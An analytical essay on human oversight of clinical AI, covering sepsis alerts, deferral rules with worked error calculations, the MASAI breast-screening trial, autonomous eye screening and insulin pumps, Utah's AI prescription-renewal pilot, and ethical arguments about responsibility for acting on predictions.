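In a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) write that human review "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that requiring a human to be constantly available is unrealistic and may increase the risk.

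The Kenyan figures fit this description better than the TREWS figures do. Clinicians declined to confirm 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so they were not approving everything. But a high rejection rate does not prove that they reviewed the alerts carefully, because a busy doctor can also dismiss alerts mechanically. To judge how careful the reviews were, a hospital would have to check how many of the patients whose alerts were dismissed turned out to have sepsis.

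Sebin and Karaman Sebin also argue that some harms are hard for a single reviewer to see. They cite research showing that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. If a model uses that reading, some of these patients will get a falsely low score and no alert. The nurse then has nothing to review, and even a careful check of every alert on the ward would not reveal the pattern. To find it, someone has to compare missed cases across groups of patients.

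Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input to their deliberations, that communities have the power to suspend harmful systems, and that institutions carry more of the liability, because they think the present arrangement puts responsibility on individuals. Only the power to suspend systems would directly address the missing alerts, and only if communities received figures broken down by group.

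### Monitoring after launch

A model that worked at launch can get worse without anyone on the ward noticing. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. Its positive predictive value fell while its false positives rose. If a model's positive predictive value drops from 20% to 10%, staff review ten alerts for each true case instead of five, and they may start to ignore the alerts.

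Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends at launch. The finding shows only that the studies did not report formal oversight, since researchers writing about a model may not mention a committee that meets every month. Yesil also does not give the review's title or authors, and 12 studies cannot represent hospitals in general.

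The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The pause depended on nurses being able to report the problem and on someone having the power to switch the alerts off, but it does not show that the hospital had a routine system for finding such problems.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that a routine system could measure things including overrides, unresolved outputs, the time staff spend checking, waiting times and differences between groups of patients. Each measure would have a named person responsible for it and a preset limit. Crossing that limit would trigger a response, such as changing the threshold or suspending the model. For the sepsis alert, the hospital might investigate if a quarter of alerts were still unopened after an hour.

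Setting these limits is the difficult part. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for research on which measures should trigger action and how to track alert fatigue and loss of skill. A fall in positive predictive value may mean the model has become outdated, or that staff are preventing sepsis in the patients it flags. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also acknowledge that little evidence shows governance processes themselves reduce harm, and present their own controls as safeguards to be tested.

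## Systems that act or sort patients without a clinician deciding each case

A ward with one spare hour and ten alerts cannot review each alert carefully. Instead of asking staff to approve everything, a hospital can hide the predictions it trusts least, send only some cases to a clinician, or let the software act and check its work afterwards. The table runs from the least automatic arrangement to the most:

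| Arrangement | Who decides | What a clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Clinician, in every case | Only predictions likely to be reliable |
| Deferral | System in some cases, clinician in the rest | The cases passed on |
| Action with full review | System | Every case, after the action |
| Action with sampling | System | A small share of cases, after the action |
| Action alone | System | Cases that somebody brings to a clinician |

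### Hiding unreliable predictions

A system that suppresses unreliable predictions needs a way to identify them, such as checking whether the patient resembles those in the training data or whether important results are missing. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021), Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model from San Diego that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. Across more than six million time windows, it withheld the score in about 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of windows from patients with sepsis. This prevents some false alarms, but staff cannot assume that a patient without a score is at low risk.

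In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, one biased prediction in five was about enough to cancel out the benefit of the others. Suppose a filter hides half of those biased predictions and mistakenly hides a tenth of the ordinary ones, leaving 10% of cases with a biased prediction and 72% with an ordinary one. Given the effects measured without heatmaps, accuracy would rise by 0.72 × 2.9 − 0.10 × 11.3, or about one percentage point, so even a mediocre filter would be worth having.

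That calculation assumes that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they would if the system did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). The clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% when shown inaccurate predictions. When the researchers hid the inaccurate predictions and told clinicians that the system had abstained, accuracy recovered to 64%.

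But the clinicians made different mistakes. When the system abstained, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than when they worked without AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing much was wrong. If so, a notice saying "no estimate available" will not be enough to prevent this misreading on a sepsis ward, because these clinicians had received a similar notice.

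### Sending only some cases to a clinician

Deferral takes the clinician out of some cases altogether. The usual rule compares expected losses, meaning the probability of each error multiplied by the harm it does. For each case, the system decides if

model's expected loss ≤ clinician's expected loss + cost of review

and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. The cost of review includes the clinician's time and any harm from the delay.

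Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases, 800 of them clear and 200 unclear. The model is wrong in 2% of the clear cases and 20% of the unclear ones, and the clinician in 5% and 10%:

| | Errors in 800 clear cases | Errors in 200 unclear cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Clinician alone | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model decides clear cases, clinician unclear ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

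Dividing cases between the model and the clinician works better than using either alone because they are good at different cases. It also prevents the clinician from changing the model's correct answers to wrong ones in the clear cases, which was the problem in the override condition.

Whether the clinician should decide the unclear cases depends on the burden of review. If each review counts as a twentieth of an error, the split has a total loss of 36 + 10 = 46, still below the model's 56. If each review counts as more than a tenth of an error, the model should decide the unclear cases too, even though the clinician is better at them. This might apply to a hospital with no doctor on site at night.

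Counting errors equally can also mislead. Suppose the model's errors in the clear cases are all missed sepsis and the clinician's are all unneeded antibiotics. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as unneeded antibiotics, the model's 2% error rate gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 per clear case, and the clinician's 5% error rate gives 0.05. The clinician should therefore decide these cases, despite making more than twice as many errors, unless review itself adds a loss of more than 0.13 per case.

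#### Where the rule breaks down

In practice, the hospital usually relies on the model's own confidence to separate clear cases from unclear ones, and that confidence may be miscalibrated. Suppose the model is overconfident in 50 of the 200 unclear cases, and these 50 contain 30 of the 40 errors it would make in the unclear cases. The model then decides 850 cases and makes 46 errors, while the clinician decides 150 and makes 15. The total is 61 errors, one more than if the clinician had decided every case.

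The patients may also change. If a new clinic sends patients unlike those in the training data, the model's error rate in the "clear" cases might rise from 2% to 7%. The split would then produce 76 errors instead of 36, and no clinician would see the cases with the additional errors. Random checks help, but a small check can miss the increase. Checking 40 of the 800 clear cases would find about one error at the old rate and about three at the new one, but there would still be about a 22% chance of finding no more than one at the new rate.

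The clinician's error rate may also change under deferral. The 10% comes from a normal mix of cases, and seeing only hard ones all day is tiring. If the rate doubled to 20%, the split would produce 56 errors, no fewer than the model alone. Clinicians may also learn what normal looks like from routine cases, though it is unclear from the colonoscopy studies how quickly skill fades. The error rate could instead fall, since a reader who expects more disease may look harder. A hospital can find out only by measuring its clinicians' error rate on the cases they receive under deferral.

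### Sorting breast scans

Researchers at Google developed CoDoC, an early medical version of this rule, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC uses the scores from an existing diagnostic model and does not read scans itself. It learns from past cases that include the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the model, and it passes new cases in that range to clinicians.

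A calculation from past breast scans in the United Kingdom, where two radiologists normally read each scan, found that CoDoC would have cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. The radiologists had read those scans in the ordinary way, so the study could not show how they would perform if they read only deferred cases. CoDoC also needs new data on both the model and the clinicians whenever either changes.

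The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a more cautious kind of sorting on real patients. Swedish screening programmes also normally have two radiologists read every scan. The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10 to determine how many radiologists would read it. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score, roughly a tenth of the total, and one read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans, but radiologists still decided which women to call back.

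Hernström and colleagues published the cancer-detection results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues followed in January 2026 with interval cancers, those found after a clear screen and before the next one:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
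| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. The interval-cancer rate matters more for safety because it would reveal cancers that a single reader had missed. It was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new arrangement met that standard, but the trial does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

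Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused trouble. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many were of each kind. The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together, so the marks may explain much of the gain in detection. It covered one screening programme and one product.

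The MASAI trial is good evidence that most scans do not need a second reader when software sorts them. A radiologist looked at every scan, so the trial gives no direct evidence about removing the first reader.

### Diagnosing and dosing alone

LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs, and no clinician interprets them before the patient hears the result. High blood sugar can damage the vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight. A member of staff in a primary care office photographs both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it recommends referral to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it recommends another test in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

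In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, they set minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. In 819 patients, the system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people screened have the disease. At those rates, the system refers 87 of the 100 and misses 13. It also refers about 84 people who do not have the disease. An unneeded referral takes up an appointment. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test will often catch it if the patient comes back.

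In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system only for adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with a specified camera. People with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision were to see a specialist instead. The system does not check for other eye diseases, so a negative result does not rule them out.

An immediate answer can improve care. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral. Everyone offered the AI test completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those given a referral. But nine of the 25 with an abnormal AI result did not go on to see an eye specialist.

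#### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin delivery acts on a forecast far more often than any clinician could. The sensor sends a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. Control-IQ, a widely used system, predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It lowers the background insulin if the forecast falls below 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70 and raises it above 160. If the forecast is above 180, it can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour and at 60% of the calculated amount.

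Holding back 40% of the dose reduces the unnecessary insulin a patient receives if the forecast was too high. If the forecast was right, the pump can correct again later. When the sensor signal is lost for more than about 20 minutes, the pump returns to the rate the patient and clinician programmed.

Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ in 168 people with type 1 diabetes in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). The share of time glucose spent in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and remained at 59% in the comparison group, who used a sensor and a pump without this automation. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, after a problem with the pump equipment.

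Too much insulin can kill, but regulators accept automated insulin systems because each automatic dose is small, the next glucose reading shows its effect, and the device falls back to a known setting when it loses information. The patient can also respond to alarms and switch the automation off, and still has to enter meals. A confused or sedated hospital patient cannot do these things, so a nurse has to take over that part of the oversight.

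### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has set out to automate the renewal of existing prescriptions, a decision that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Doctronic, an American company, runs the chatbot that handles the requests. The chatbot acts on an AI assessment rather than forecasting a risk, like the woman's 15% risk. It gives no probability whose calibration evaluators could check, so they have to look at its disagreements with physicians and at what happens to patients.

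#### The legal waiver

A 2024 Utah law lets the state suspend particular rules so that companies can test AI under supervision, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the waiver for Doctronic. Officials and the company signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The software may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription, and the state's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for doing so without a licence. The division gives similar protection to clinicians who only lend their name as prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient.

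The waiver covers nothing else that Doctronic does. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and injured patients keep their right to sue. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The state also says that the waiver is not an endorsement.

#### From request to pharmacy

The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and drug, then checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. It asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise a physician takes over. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

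The software cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The original list still had 192 drugs with very different risks, from vitamin E to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing a vitamin for an unneeded month does little harm, but a patient whose kidney function has worsened since the last visit could bleed if a blood thinner is renewed at the same dose. The renewal questions are meant to find such changes, but some patients will not know that their health has changed.

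This made access to medical records an early point of dispute. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require that the software have access to the patient's existing record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, later listed changes to the pilot, including better requirements for records and continuity of care and the removal of one drug.

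#### Three phases of review

Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software issues renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. The company has to meet safety requirements before moving to the next phase.

Utah has since applied the same pattern to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began a pilot in September in which software prescribes acne treatments that patients put on the skin:

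| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Software issues, physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Software issues, physician checks a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

The final phase gives individual patients much less protection than the phase before it. A faulty renewal has a 5% chance of being checked in the monthly sample, and by then the patient may have finished a 30-day supply. The state can use the sample to estimate how often the software is wrong, but the check will usually come too late to correct a particular mistake.

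Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which reviewers check a 10% sample of decisions instead of every one. If 3% of renewals were unsafe, 1,000 renewals would include 30 unsafe ones, and reviewers would see about three of them.

#### The medical board's request

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the program immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In its letter, the board argues that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

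The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was already reviewing every order, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to share data and involve the board in judging later proposals.

The reply answers the request for an immediate halt better than it answers the underlying objection. Physician approval protects patients in the first phase, but the board objects to renewal without that approval, which is the purpose of the later phases. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern about renewals approved without a physician's review at the time. Defenders can reply that the software should be compared with ordinary practice, where, as Doctronic's proposal points out, clinicians often renew prescriptions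 without speaking to the patient. The software might ask more questions than a busy doctor does, and the pilot could test whether they are the right ones.

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the program. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

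#### Early results

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefit.

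Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians thought the software was overly cautious in 31% of the requests it declined to renew.

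This means that for every 100 requests, the first physician questioned six or seven renewals, including about two that neither physician found appropriate. Automatic renewal would have sent all the questioned renewals to the pharmacy. Some of the questions may have been unnecessary, since the state's presentation reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. But the 97% figure is generous, because a second physician could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, while a second review of the approved renewals might have raised new objections.

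Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements from information that the software had collected, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The state has started an independent evaluation, which will also need more patients. Even if none of the first 250 came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the first 1,250 did, the upper limit would be about 0.24%.

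#### Position in December 2026

Seven months after the January launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) included Doctronic among the state's pilots. According to published reports, as of December 2026, physicians therefore still approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and automatic renewal is planned. Perrone reported in July that the company expected to make the change soon.

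The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Based on the signature dates, the pilot needed that extension to continue beyond October 2026. But the medical board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, so the first term would end in January 2027.

These systems could be given a wider scope before there is evidence to support it. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list once it has shown that the system is safe. In a commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Nolla's move from renewals to first prescriptions did go through a separate approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether federal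 device law also applies.

### Which decisions can run automatically

Each of these systems has a narrow task. The eye software checks for one disease, the pump adjusts one drug, and Doctronic's software can only continue treatment that a clinician has started. Because the tasks are narrow, researchers can measure error by comparing each output with a specialist's reading, a later cancer diagnosis or the next glucose level. The measure used in Utah, agreement between physicians and the software, is the weakest so far because it does not show that patients were better off.

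The reason speed justifies automation varies by system. An insulin pump has to deliver each dose before anyone could approve it, and an eye test at the clinic reaches people who would never keep a separate appointment. The benefit of automating prescription renewals depends on whether the patient would otherwise run out of the drug. A patient who could reach a doctor the same afternoon gains little from skipping the doctor's check.

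Whether an error can be reversed depends on when it is caught as well as on the action itself. A pump can cut back after five minutes, and a missed case of eye disease may wait a year, but a review at the end of the month cannot undo a bleed caused by the wrong dose of a blood thinner. This is a reason to set the level of review drug by drug. For example, Doctronic's software could renew a vitamin automatically while a physician still approved the blood thinner.

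Each system also gives patients some way to reach a person, but it can fail. Nine of the 25 young people with abnormal eye tests did not reach a specialist, and a patient who feels well has no reason to ask for a physician about a renewal. Systems that act alone therefore need someone to look for patients who have dropped out of care, as well as a button for those who want help.

Automatic blood cultures on the surgical ward would come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the hospital would still have to measure how many useful cultures the rule produced and how many contaminated samples led to needless treatment.

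## Moral responsibility for acting on a prediction

The hospital could count useful and contaminated samples to learn whether automatic blood cultures do more good than harm. It would still have to decide whether it owes the woman on the surgical ward a clinician's decision even when software makes fewer mistakes. It may owe her that because somebody must be able to answer to her for what happened. People also argue that a clinician has to weigh one kind of error against another, and that she deserves attention as an individual.

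### Someone who can answer to the patient

Suppose the woman gets antibiotics because of her 15% risk, turns out not to have sepsis, and develops a severe gut infection from the drugs. She asks the hospital why it treated her. The argument from answerability assumes that the hospital owes her reasons and a person who will answer for the harm. It also assumes that software cannot be that person, since it cannot regret what happened or face discipline. Its defenders conclude that a clinician must decide before anyone acts on a prediction.

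Both premises are plausible, but they do not fully support that conclusion. A medical director can answer for a rule, as somebody already does when nurses give vaccines under a standing order without asking a doctor each time. The director could tell the woman that about 15 in 100 patients with her readings develop sepsis, and that early antibiotics help those patients more than they harm the rest. That is a real reason, but a poor one if she had the same gut infection after an earlier course, because a doctor who asked would have found out. So every rule needs a named person who answers for it, and a clinician should make the decision whenever facts about the patient could change it.

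A clinician may also decide for reasons that the patient could not accept. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes more fully the heart-pump interviews with 17 clinicians at three American hospitals. Some surgeons said that a recent run of deaths affects whether they take on another high-risk patient, because insurers compare each team's death rate with the expected rate. Few surgeons would want to tell a patient that he cannot have a pump because earlier patients died. If a hospital wrote that reason into a rule, people could at least see it and object.

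### Weighing one mistake against another

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of being wrong when evidence falls short of proof. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, built a well-known argument on it:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
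4. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves an ethical judgement.

Richard Rudner's example is a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poison. We would want to be much surer that the drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so nobody can judge how bad it would be to accept it wrongly without knowing how people will use the vaccine.

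Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that people may hold a degree of belief without accepting any further hypothesis about it. That answer is more convincing for a person's beliefs than for a model's prediction. Before the model could output 15%, its developers had to accept a definition of sepsis and decide that their data were good enough. A model trained on a narrower definition would tend to predict lower risks, so fewer patients would cross a 10% threshold.

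Inductive risk therefore gives a good reason to think that somebody makes a value judgement whenever a prediction leads to action. To show that this must be a clinician, one has to add the premise that nobody else could make a good judgement in advance. Jeffrey's vaccine example gives this premise some support, since the harm an error does depends on the action and the patient, and staff often learn about both only at the bedside.

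Patients could state their preferences beforehand. Some philosophers have suggested a questionnaire, modelled on the ones investors fill in about financial risk, so that software can apply each patient's threshold. The wording could sway the answers, and many people have no settled view on how bad an unnecessary biopsy would be. Patients may also feel differently once they are ill. Designers would need to provide a sensible default and an easy way to change the answers. Even so, such a system might respect a patient's values better than a hurried doctor who never asks about them.

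### The patient as an individual

The heart-pump teams kept asking whether the model's outputs were facts or predictions. Some thought it unethical to apply "populational statistics" to one patient. A cardiologist helping with the design wanted to present the output as a summary of 100 similar patients, because he expected colleagues to dispute a personal prediction by pointing out what made the patient different. A surgeon suggested a separate model for each group of patients.

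Even if 15 of every 100 earlier patients with the woman's readings developed sepsis, applying that figure to her is a prediction, because it assumes that she resembles them in the ways that matter. She also belongs to many groups. Sepsis might develop in 15% of patients with her heart rate and white cell count, in 25% of those who also had a bowel operation two days ago, and in 8% of those who also have a normal lactate. All three figures could come from well-calibrated models, so none of them is the single true risk for her.

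Clinical experience comes from past patients, as a model's predictions do. This weakens the moral objection that acting on a prediction treats a patient only as a member of a group, when the hospital owes her treatment as an individual. One interviewed physician valued the model because it drew on thousands of cases, whereas he was looking at 100 and "overweighting the last three I saw." A surgeon argued that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than the illness would suggest. If he is right, he has learned it from earlier motivated patients, so an objection to all group evidence would rule out his judgement along with the model's.

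A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. To treat the woman as an individual, staff should take account of the relevant facts they can reasonably find out about her and let her preferences count. A doctor who looks at the 15% and clicks "approve" does neither. Software that asked about earlier infections might take better account of the facts, but it is less clear that it could replace being heard by someone who understands what it is to be ill and afraid. The heart-pump clinicians insisted that they had to see and talk to a patient, and social workers hesitated to judge invented cases because they had not met the person or the family. Clinicians can give patients this kind of attention without approving every alert.

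According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, judges have long been reluctant to treat a statistical association as proof of what injured a particular person. But judges are trying to establish what has already happened to that person, whereas a doctor has to choose before the outcome is known and cannot avoid using evidence about other patients.

### The harm a required approval can do

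The main argument against requiring a clinician's approval is that the requirement can lead to deaths. If a system makes fewer serious errors acting alone than with a clinician's approval, the requirement causes avoidable harm to patients. Its supporters therefore have to explain how patients benefit from it in return.

In the earlier hypothetical calculation, review raised a model's error rate from 5% to about 8.3%, or about 325 extra errors over 10,000 decisions. If one in 50 of those errors caused a death, six or seven more people would die. Their families could also demand an explanation, and wanting a doctor to be responsible would not be a good one.

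The argument depends on the system doing better alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* notes that recent results on complex reasoning contradict the old principle in medical informatics that a person and a computer together do better than either alone, but adds that these tests do not cover all of clinical practice. For now, the premise is well supported for some narrow tasks, but not for most decisions on a ward.

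The comparison also depends on what care is available. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that regulators eventually evaluate some systems as independent tools that can work where medical resources are limited. In a clinic with no doctor, requiring a doctor to approve every output may leave patients with no assessment.

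Removing clinician review of a model's predictions can reduce errors overall but increase them for some patients. Suppose a clinician and a model together make errors in 10% of cases, both among 900 patients from a majority group and among 100 from a minority. The model alone makes errors in 5% of the majority's cases and 20% of the minority's. Without review, total errors fall from 100 to 65, but the minority's errors double from 10 to 20. Minority patients could reasonably object to the change. The hospital might keep review for them alone while it tries to correct the model.

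### Tested results and explanations

A doctor may not be able to explain why the model gave 15%. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that requiring such an explanation to justify acting on a prediction holds software to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors' own reasoning is often hidden too, and the explanation they give afterwards may not be the real reason for their decision.

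London also points out that convincing explanations have hurt patients. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. He concludes that where medicine understands causes poorly, careful tests of results should count for more than explanations. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed. He would restrict each system to the task on which researchers have tested it.

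One objection is that trials of aspirin measured what happened to patients, while most studies of models measure only how often the output was right. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which London co-wrote, cites reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care. London asks for trials that measure outcomes important to patients, so the objection applies mainly to people who use his argument to defend a model on accuracy alone.

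The comparison with drugs is also weaker because a model can become less accurate as patients and treatments change, whereas aspirin stays the same. One of the heart-pump hospitals had chosen a model that five randomised trials had validated, according to the researchers. It stopped using the model a year later, after two journal articles reported that such models were badly miscalibrated. London accepts that his argument therefore requires repeated testing.

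A harder case is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Doctors who used the model to decide who could go home might send home people who needed intensive care. London replies that the model was right about the risk under usual care and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different question. That is correct, but somebody has to notice the mismatch first, and one good way to do so is to see that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

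The patient's claim to reasons is partly separate from the question of responsibility. A doctor who prescribes lithium can explain, without knowing how it works, that it helped more people than the alternative did in a fair test, and can describe the people it didn't help. The same kind of reason could justify acting on a well-tested model. But the patient may also want to know which entries raised her risk, so that she can point out a wrong one. For that, a list of inputs is more useful than an account of the model's mathematics.

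### The same probability and different acts

Imagine 100 patients on life support, each with a predicted 90% chance of dying in hospital. If the prediction is accurate for continued treatment, ten of them would survive. How bad it is to be wrong about those ten depends on what the doctor does:

| Act, for all 100 patients | Consequence for the ten who would have survived |
|---|---|
| Order another scan | Some discomfort and a small risk from being moved |
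| Give a drug with serious side effects | Possible side effects from a drug they may not have needed |
| Talk about what they would want if they were dying | Distress, though their answers may be useful later |
| Withdraw life support | Death |

Withdrawing life support because of a prediction differs from other decisions based on predictions mainly in the size of the harm, which the treatment threshold already takes into account. Whether it also differs in some other way is a harder question.

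Some irreversible acts need much less certainty than withdrawing treatment does. Doctors cannot take back a conversation about dying, yet they rightly start one when the risk of death is much lower than 90%. Waiting can be irreversible too, since a patient with untreated sepsis cannot get the lost hours back. Reversibility matters mainly because it leaves time to correct a mistake. If three more days of intensive care would let doctors recognise six of the ten patients who would survive with treatment, then withdrawing at once means those six die. Waiting means three more days of intensive care for everyone else. A calculation that includes waiting as an option already accounts for both outcomes.

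Doing harm may also be worse than allowing it. A doctor who gives a needless drug causes its side effects, while a doctor who misses sepsis allows the infection to cause harm. The earlier 10% threshold for antibiotics weighed one unit of harm against nine of benefit. If harm the doctor causes counts double, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, and the woman with a 15% risk would go untreated. It is hard to see why she should accept that, since missed sepsis is just as bad for her even if the doctor only allowed the harm, and the doctor has taken on a duty to treat her.

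The distinction between killing and allowing death explains the special weight of withdrawing treatment no better. A man on a ventilator and a man who has just arrived and needs one may each have a 90% chance of dying. If stopping treatment were killing and not starting it were allowing death, the doctor would need to be surer of the prediction before taking the first man off the ventilator than before withholding one from the second. Many medical ethicists reject this, because either man would die of his illness, and because doctors who could never stop a treatment would hesitate to try it. The doctor also knows more about the man on the ventilator, having seen how he responded to it. The distinction has more force if the doctor takes the ventilator from a man who wants it to give it to someone with better odds of survival.

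Withdrawing life support also removes any chance to learn that the prediction was wrong, which is how self-fulfilling predictions go unnoticed. Suppose doctors treated 100 similar patients in the past. They withdrew life support from 50, and all 50 died. They continued it for the other 50, and 40 died. The recorded death rate is 90%. But if the two groups were equally ill, the risk with continued treatment was only 80%, so 20 of every 100 patients would survive instead of ten. A model's prediction of a 90% risk of death is therefore weaker evidence for withdrawing life support than for ordering another scan, because earlier withdrawals helped to produce the figure.

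That is a reason for hospitals to delay such decisions and to study patients whose treatment continued, but not to keep a man on life support against his wishes so that later predictions improve.

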